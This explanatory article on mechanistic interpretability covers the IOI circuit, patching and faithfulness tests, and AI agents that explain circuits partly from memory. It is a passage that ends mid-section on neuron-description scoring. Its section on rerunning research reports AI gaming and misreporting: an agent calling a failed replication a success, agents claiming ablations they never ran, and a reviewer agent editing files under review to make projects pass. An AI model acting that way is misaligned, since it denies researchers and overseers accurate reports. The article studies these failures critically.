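# Can plausible guesses pass as mechanistic findings in interpretability research?

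## What a mechanistic claim says and how it is checked

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain how the networks produce their behaviour. A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and no programmer decides what any part of the network will do. Researchers try to work that out afterwards. Their results are mechanistic claims, which are statements about which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, and how. For example, a researcher might claim that a particular component in the tenth layer of a language model copies a person's name from earlier in a sentence to the end of it.

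Researchers test mechanistic claims with a few standard experiments and scores. Some explanations do well on these tests even though they could have been written without examining the model. Such an explanation is a prior-driven guess, meaning it comes from general knowledge of language models or of the task and not from evidence about the model under study. The guess may be true, but it becomes a finding only when a test has distinguished it from false explanations that sound just as good. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that a sceptical reader given a single claim such as "this head is an induction head" cannot tell whether the researcher identified the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also locate the field's difficulty in the step from observations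 inside a model to a mechanism that explains them.

### The parts of a transformer

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the transformer as the field's main object of study. The transformer is the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

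It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector at a given position after layer L is

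h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, a_k is the contribution of the attention heads in layer k, and m_k is the contribution of that layer's MLP.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives. The head then collects a "value" vector from each position, weights the values by those shares, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a word when the word's position gets a large share. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separate from what it copies, so researchers can study each on its own.

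An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information already at each position, treating each position separately. Researchers often associate MLPs with recalling facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

A model's activations are all the intermediate numbers it computes for an input. They change with every new text, while the weights stay fixed after training. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace a single head's contribution and let the rest of the calculation run. Researchers use such experiments to look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task.

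### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

One much-studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with its indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. The correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

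The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure.

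At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal that this token has occurred before, and where. Previous-token heads and induction heads together produce the same signal in two steps. First, previous-token heads at "went", the word after the first "John", store the information that "John" came just before. Induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went", because its stored predecessor matches the current token, and their output also marks "John" as a repeat.

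The remaining steps happen at the final word, "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal that the name is repeated. They then alter the queries of the name-mover heads so that those heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads copy whatever name they attend to into the output. Because they now attend mostly to "Mary", the logit of "Mary" rises.

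The full circuit also contains two classes of head that the simple procedure does not require. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | stores which token came before | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repeat and its position | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
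| Induction | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | lowers the name movers' attention to "John" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name-mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name-mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name-mover | final "to" | varies | replaces the name movers if they fail | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

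The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal along one route, from a head to a later component, with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept the routes where this lowered the logit difference. Then they tested what each head did. For the name movers, they calculated what a head would write if it gave all its attention to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

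Some of the team's findings would have been hard to predict from the task. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and the position has more than twice the effect. When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The account covers attention heads but leaves the MLPs unexplained, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is disabled.

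### The usual checks

The simplest check is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's contribution with zero or with its average over many inputs and sees whether the model performs the behaviour less well. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar of the originals but remove the information about which name appears twice.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards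 "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and both are completed by a location, so the experiment can't identify the components that handle those shared features.

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting a value from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal value into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. This is roughly what happens with the name movers and their backups. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows for idealised cases that some interactions between components cannot be detected by any experiment that patches one site at a time.

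A faithfulness test checks a whole circuit at once. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives. For the 26-head IOI circuit, the logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference changed by only 0.1, so the less complete circuit did at least as well on this measure.

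The researchers therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. When they removed random groups or entire classes of heads, the full circuit stayed close to the model, but the cut-down circuit did not. However, a deliberate search for damaging combinations found cases where the full circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The cut-down circuit did about equally badly in those cases.

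For single neurons and other small units, researchers often write a short description, such as "active on names of cities". They score it by how well someone who has only the description can predict the unit's activations on new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this score cannot distinguish a description of what the unit does from a description of something that merely tends to occur at the same time.

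Finally, if human researchers have already explained a model's behaviour, the developers of a new method can count how often its explanations match the published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used this check on an AI agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that the agent's language model could describe the IOI circuit from memory.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

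Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces readers, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. A model trained on human-written explanations, for instance, can give reasons that people find natural, but it may not have used them. To show the danger, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

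Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They also reject scoring against human-provided correct answers, because those bring in people's prior ideas of what the model ought to do.

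Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask for measures of how faithful it is. Circuit faithfulness is such a measure, but it measures only how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves. The cut-down IOI circuit preserved nearly all of that behaviour while omitting heads that influence the model's output in normal operation. Six years after Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, Barez and colleagues still list it as a problem in the field that researchers show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether those explanations match the model.

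Plausible explanations of transformers are easy to produce, because much of the literature describes the same few types of attention head. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists copying heads, previous-token heads, induction heads, copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token already present in the text, and successor heads, which map an item to the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form early in training in models of every size they examined, except those with only one layer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that largely the same heads are used in the indirect object identification (IOI) task and a differently structured task about coloured objects.

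Someone who has read these papers can therefore write a plausible account of a new task before running any experiment. For a task that involves repetition and copying, the account would be that an early head detects the repeat, a middle head passes the signal on and a late head copies the answer. This is the default hypothesis for the task. Haklay and colleagues observe that because so few behaviours are well established, there are few likely hypotheses, and an AI agent can get close to the published answer by informed guessing.

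If the same kinds of head recur across models, guesses from the catalogue will often be correct, and Barez and colleagues find support for recurring attention patterns and circuits across models and tasks. Starting from the default hypothesis is therefore sensible, but taking the conclusion from the catalogue as well is a problem. A default account would have missed the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which surprised their discoverers. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) argues that the catalogue also has gaps, because some heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models test only whether a token has appeared before, and it places them outside the induction, previous-token and duplicate-token classes.

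### How much a passed test is worth

A passed test supports an explanation only to the extent that true explanations pass more often than guesses do. Probability theory expresses this as a likelihood ratio:

P(pass | true) / P(pass | guess)

By Bayes' rule, when an explanation passes the test, the odds that it is true are multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the probability that a true explanation passes, and the denominator is the probability that a plausible but false one passes.

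Suppose that 30% of the explanations researchers propose are true, that true ones pass a test 90% of the time, and that false guesses pass it 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 explanations, 300 are true and 270 of those pass. Of the 700 false ones, 560 pass. So 270 of the 830 that pass are true, which means that passing the test raises the probability that an explanation is true from 30% to about 33%.

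If false guesses pass only 10% of the time, 70 of them pass alongside the same 270 true explanations, and confidence in an explanation that passes rises to about 79%. The increase comes entirely from rejecting more false guesses.

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.125 on the lenient test and 9 on the strict one. It would take nineteen passes on independent lenient tests to match one pass on the strict test. Repeating the same lenient test nineteen times would not be enough, because a guess that passes it once will usually pass it again.

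The IOI study includes a lenient test. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small depends on detecting repetition, a sentence that repeats both names should confuse it. They added a clause that mentioned the correct name a second time, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of sentences, up from 0.7%. A control clause that mentioned the subject again had no such effect. The prediction was right, but Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. Anyone who guessed that the model tracks repeated names would have predicted the same failure, so the result is only weak evidence for the claims about particular heads.

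Šekrst and Geld treat a more demanding test as the standard. Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found signs of an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would have been unlikely if the supposed Texas representation had stood for something else. Some doubt remains because the researchers identified the representations using a substitute network that imitates the original.

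Most papers report how well their explanations score, which informs the numerator of the ratio, but the denominator needs separate experiments. A guess-only baseline is the score reached by someone who has the same question but no access to the model's internals. A random control repeats the analysis on an untrained network, a random set of components or something similarly uninformative. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who ablate a circuit also ablate random sets of components of the same size, and complain that such comparisons are often missing.

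*Position* (2026), a paper calling on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, describes the resulting error with the phrase "Validation is not identification." A high faithfulness score validates an explanation, but identifying the mechanism also requires grounds for ruling out rival explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits can remain for one behaviour even after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. The IOI circuit itself has no sharp boundary. Wang and colleagues picked its eight backup heads with an arbitrary cut-off, and they report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

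*Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes that researchers set a numerical threshold before they begin, so that they cannot quietly weaken a claim that fails. This guards against one kind of storytelling, but even a threshold set in advance does little good if guesses also clear it. The guess-only baseline shows whether they do. It slightly overstates how well false explanations score, because some guesses will happen to be true. But when the baseline is close to the score of the method being tested, a good score is weak evidence that the method has found anything in the model.

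## An AI agent that explains circuits already described in the literature

A guess-only baseline matters most when the researcher might already know the answer. This can happen when the researcher is a language model, because its training text may include the published findings. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments, to explain circuits in other models. They ran into this problem when they tried the agent on circuits that people had already explained.

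### The agent and its scores

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It has to work out what each component of a given circuit does. It receives 20 example prompts, a list of the components and the position in the text where each one acts.

The agent studies the components one at a time, starting with attention patterns and "logit lens" results for ten prompts. The logit lens converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next words, skipping the layers in between. In each round that follows, the agent interprets the latest results, writes down several hypotheses and requests more experiments, including activation patching and tests on prompts of its own. When no more experiments seem necessary, it writes a short description of the component. Claude then uses the descriptions and summaries of the evidence to group the components by function, one text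 position at a time.

In one run the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the IOI circuit. It saw that the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything, then planned tests with other verbs, a different name order and a third person. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's name. This resembles the published description, but Wang and colleagues attributed the choice between the two names to the S-inhibition heads, while the agent attributed it to head 9.9.

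The team used six circuits from earlier papers. Their version of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out the eight backup heads.

| Task | Example and expected continuation | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
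| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → "O" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | a list of objects, then "What color is the pencil?" → "blue" | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | "The apple is in Box F… Box F contains the" → "apple" | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A second language model, GPT-5, acts as the judge. It reads a description from the agent and picks the published description from the same circuit that fits it best. Haklay and colleagues calculate three scores:

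- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose individual descriptions the judge matches to the correct published group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the descriptions of the agent's groups. If the agent forms m groups K_1, …, K_m, the score is (1/m) Σ_j (1/|K_j|) × (number of components in K_j that the judge places correctly), so every group counts equally, whatever its size.
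- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and the judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published groups, one to one, in whichever way gives the most agreement, and reports the share of components that end up in the right place.

The team analysed every component three times and repeated the grouping five times for each analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. Its explanations were fairly close to the published ones but usually did not match them fully.

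For comparison, the team built a one-shot system that gives Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asks for a description in a single pass. This system cannot run follow-up experiments or test alternative explanations, but it did about as well as the agent.

Haklay and colleagues think the agent's experiments are a real advantage that their scores don't reward, because the scores measure only final answers. But the agent may also gain little from running more experiments. Barez and colleagues note that current interpretability tools give agents no clear gains, and research in other fields suggests this may be because agents often fail to use the evidence they find. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examines 6,596 experiments by agents diagnosing faults. Only 24.1% of the agents' choices could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% of random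 choices. The agents still came across distinguishing evidence in 91% of sessions, but they gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) similarly reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of more than 25,000 runs across eight fields.

An agent can also earn part of the score without running an experiment. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all four MLPs and the other contains all eight heads, so an agent that separates heads from MLPs gets a perfect component assignment score. In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the agent is told the text position where each of the 18 heads acts, and grouping the heads by position alone would place 10 of them correctly, or 56%. These are calculations from the published tables, and Haklay and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

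### What the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude had memorised the published results. They named the IOI circuit, gave Claude one example sentence and asked it to list every head and its role. Claude had no web access and ran no experiments.

Claude's printed answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in their published classes. It omits the two negative name movers and adds two wrong heads to the duplicate-token class. If Claude had submitted this list as its analysis, it would have placed 89% of the heads correctly from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but made more mistakes, such as describing two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads.

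None of this was obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Haklay and colleagues were surprised that both systems made mistakes on the IOI circuit, since the model could list the answers. An imperfect score therefore doesn't show that a model worked the answer out for itself.

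Entity tracking shows that a model can describe a circuit roughly correctly without remembering the paper. Claude said in every run that it did not know the published circuit, but it often gave a general account of how such a circuit would have to work. In this account, early heads link each object to its box, middle heads carry that information forward, and late heads attend from the question back to the right box and copy its contents. Haklay and colleagues judged this broadly consistent with the published account.

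Claude's guess gets the details wrong. According to the published account, several groups of heads work out and pass along the position of the correct object, and the final group uses this position to fetch the object. Claude's guess leaves out the positional signal. It also puts the final step in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small, whereas the published heads for that step are in layers 14 to 29 of LLaMA-7B. A judge that chooses among four broad descriptions has little chance to penalise these errors. An experiment that changed the positional signal to point to a different box would distinguish the two accounts, because only the published one predicts that the model would then fetch the wrong object.

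### Adding noise to the evidence

Having the answer in memory is different from using it. To see how much Claude depended on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them:

shown result = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

Shuffling an attention pattern moves the attention weights to random words. Shuffling logit lens results reassigns the probabilities to random tokens, and shuffling patching results does the same with the measured changes in probability. Claude receives the true results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. The team tested α values of 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 on the IOI circuit, with three random seeds for each.

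Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then dropped sharply, for both the agent and the one-shot system. The drop is evidence against pure recall, because a system that ignored its experiments and recited the published circuit would have scored just as well on fully shuffled results.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Claude may have relied on memory and not needed good data, or the true pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a head puts 85% of its attention on "Mary", the recipient. At α = 0.7, about 26% remains on "Mary" while a false peak of about 60% appears on a random word. The false peak is larger, but if each prompt is shuffled differently, it moves from prompt to prompt while the smaller peak stays on the recipient. Someone comparing ten prompts could still work out what the head does.

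The drop is also consistent with Claude relying partly on memory at low noise. Claude had instructions to base its conclusions only on the experimental results. It may have used remembered knowledge to interpret results that roughly fitted the published account, and abandoned that account only when the data stopped making sense. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot fully explain the behaviour.

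A sharper test is to alter the evidence and check whether the answer changes with it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) did this with biology questions that agents were supposed to answer from data files. One version of each file had the relevant evidence removed, and another had it reversed. Agents based on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. The 95% fell to 41% when Zhang and Li counted only correct answers that also responded to the removal and followed the reversal. Agents followed reversed evidence in 58% of runs when gene names were visible and 93% when they were hidden, which suggests that the names had been prompting them to use prior knowledge.

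A similar experiment on the IOI circuit could give the agent results from head 7.3, an S-inhibition head, but label them as coming from head 9.9, a name mover. An agent that followed the evidence would describe an S-inhibition head, while one that relied on memory would describe a name mover. The noise test cannot distinguish between these agents, because noise removes the evidence for the right answer without supporting a different one.

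### Errors in the answer key

Some of the agent's explanations differed from the published ones because the published ones were doubtful. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues classified head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied writing, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

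They found a similar problem in the entity-tracking circuit, which four of them had helped to describe in an earlier paper. That paper assigned 40 heads to a group called value fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it. In a new test on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in fewer than half of the examples. One head attended most to it in only 2% of them. Another head most strongly promoted a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases.

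Despite these results, the heads may still play a part in fetching the object. For any head, replacing its output with one from a different prompt raised the probability of the correct answer in at most 18% of cases, so the heads usually didn't make that answer less likely. But a single description fits the group poorly, and the published description of head 2.6 may be wrong for most text.

An unreliable answer key can favour guesses over findings. An agent that guesses that head 2.6 is a previous-token head, because such heads are common, would get full credit, while one that runs careful experiments and reports a mixed pattern could lose credit.

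### Comparing heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They exchange separately the weights that decide where a head attends (the query and key weights, or KQ) and those that decide what it copies (the output and value weights, or OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

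dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the next token move after the swap. It is zero if they do not change. The team averaged the results over 40 examples of each task.

They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. If a is a head's average distance from the other heads in its own group, and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The score approaches 1 when the head fits its own group well and is negative when the head is closer to another group. The table gives the average over all heads. It leaves out the greater-than circuit, which includes MLPs.

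| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (mean) | One-shot groups (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored better than the random ones on every circuit, so the measure detects some of the structure that people found. The groups from the agent and the one-shot system scored in between. Groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the published groups, except for the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, where the correlation was close to zero.

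However, the random groups are easy to beat because they mix heads from different text positions, while the agent and the one-shot system sort heads within each position. Some of the two systems' advantage could come from this position information, and a comparison with random groups formed within each position would show how much.

The measure also does not prevent recall, since a model that remembered the published IOI groups would receive the same 0.21 as the people who discovered them. Because the score depends only on which heads are grouped together, a correct group with a false description scores as well as one with a true description. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved.

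### Circuits with no published explanation

Another way to prevent recall is to use circuits that no paper has explained. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. The transformers come from an existing collection, InterpBench, whose creators translated short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting into transformers. They then retrained each transformer so that its weights looked more natural while each component kept its function. The original program therefore provides the correct explanation. Khan and colleagues left out the collection's two IOI models because an agent might remember the published circuit.

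In one task, the model reads a sequence of letters and outputs at each position the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages those marks.

Each component has one of five tags. An INDICATOR detects a property of one token, and a MAPPER transforms the information at one position. A COMBINER merges two or more signals. An AGGREGATOR summarises several positions, for example by counting, and a ROUTER moves information between positions. In the "x" task, the MLP is an INDICATOR and the head is an AGGREGATOR.

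The team's agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), observes a component, proposes a role and tests the proposal by intervening in the model. If the test fails, it proposes another role, up to three times. It sees the list of tags only after it finishes investigating. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE chose the correct tag for 79% of components, the best result among the four language models the team tried.

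Part of that score is available without looking inside any model. The benchmark has 43 attention components, and the tags AGGREGATOR (32) and ROUTER (11) also add up to 43. The 120 MLPs match the total for MAPPER (72), COMBINER (33) and INDICATOR (15). The appendix confirms that each tag belongs to only one type of component. Someone who called every attention component an AGGREGATOR and every MLP a MAPPER would therefore get

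(32 + 72) / 163 = 104 / 163 ≈ 64%

Khan and colleagues do not report this baseline, which is calculated here from their counts. It gives the guesser one advantage, knowing which tags are most common, but it ignores the example inputs and outputs that every agent receives, which would also help a guesser. The table compares the baseline with the full system and a version that skips the validation step.

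| | Correct tags | Correct tags without validation | Correct task descriptions | Correct task descriptions without validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 73% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 68% | 25% | 24% |
| Commonest tag for each type (calculated) | 64% | – | – | – |

The best system's 79% is 15 points above the guess, which is a real improvement but much less impressive than 79% alone suggests. Qwen's 67% is only about 3 points above the guess. Judges also rated the written descriptions of components, which are harder to get right by elimination. The best average rating was 0.59 out of 1.

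HyVE also has to describe the task the whole circuit performs, but it can often take a shortcut and work this out from the examples. It is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 tasks. Claude Code described the tasks as well as HyVE did, even though it intervened in the model in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four.

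An explanation can include a guess that its intervention doesn't test. In the "x" task, HyVE's explanation was right that the attention head computes the running fraction, but wrong that the head attends more to positions containing "x". The head attends equally to all the positions so far and averages the marks. HyVE planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the answers changed. They should change under either account, so the test could show that the head matters but not how it works. Measuring the head's attention on sequences with different numbers of "x" would show which account is right.

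Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, using a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They deliberately included components that look important under the logit lens but have little effect when removed. HyVE described eight of the ten correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six with GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had produced the best-rated descriptions on the benchmark, it got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a suggestive logit-lens result as proof of a causal role.

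Newer models are also better at finding plausible components than causally important ones. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the best match among 131,072 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into recognisable parts. The best agent scored 93 out of 100 for choosing features that responded to the concept and not to similar text, close to the 99 for features chosen by experts. But when the researchers amplified the chosen features to push the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent's features scored 31 and the experts' scored 58. This score counts only the effect beyond that of a random direction, so a feature that merely occurs alongside the concept scores low.

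### Rerunning the research

Some agents now consult the literature by design. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which one agent retrieves published findings to form hypotheses, a second runs experiments and a third verifies the results. Because the hypotheses start from known mechanisms, the system relies heavily on good verification.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. The agent examines the research plan, code and data as well as the written report. It checks whether the conclusions match the results, tries to reproduce them without seeing the report, and tests whether they hold for new examples or models.

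The team applied MechEvalAgent to 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half exploring open questions, and people had written the other ten. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had found and reported 51 that they had missed. When the team removed its access to the code or its ability to run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The comparison is limited because the experts were three of the paper's authors and each project had only one reviewer.

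In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit. It reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the expected circuit, but in its own test the circuit produced −4.2% of the full model's logit difference. This means the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name, whereas the published circuit preserves most of the model's performance. Anyone who read only the report would have thought the replication had succeeded. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

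Tan (2025) gives other examples in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project. Some agents claimed to have run ablations that were not in their code. In another case, an agent's "validation" of a circuit only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with, so every listed component would pass.

Bai and colleagues report that the automated reviewer MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to make a project pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files and had a separate agent check the reproduced results.

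Reviewers also need random controls, because rerunning a lenient test does not make it stricter. MechEvalAgent found such a control in a project on how models recognise unanswerable questions. The research agent had proposed a circuit for this ability, but removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

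## Automatic scores for explanations of neurons and features

Random controls are just as useful for explanations of single neurons. A large language model has too many neurons for people to study by hand, so researchers have other language models describe the neurons and score the descriptions. A high score may not show that a description fits its neuron, because descriptions of units in untrained networks can score about as well. On one public dataset, a rule that ignores the descriptions does better than the language models that read them.

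### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP, and its activation is a single number for each token. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several things that seem unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, which is a pattern across the numbers in an activation vector, and the directions overlap slightly.

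A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover these directions. It takes one of the model's activation vectors, x, and calculates

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + c

The first line is the encoder. It produces m numbers, and the function f sets most of them to zero. Each number z_j is the activation of one feature, and d_j is that feature's direction. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the active features to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. Some designs penalise the features' total activation, while others, such as TopK, allow only a fixed number to be active at once.

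An SAE usually has many more features than its input has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a standard ratio of 32, which gives 73,728 features for the 2,304-number vectors of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Training optimizes only reconstruction and sparsity, so researchers need other evidence that the features correspond to concepts the model uses, and much of that evidence comes from automatic scores.

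### How a description is scored

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They first collected the passages on which a neuron was most active. GPT-4 read these passages along with the activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A language model acting as a simulator then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token in a mix of highly activating and random passages.

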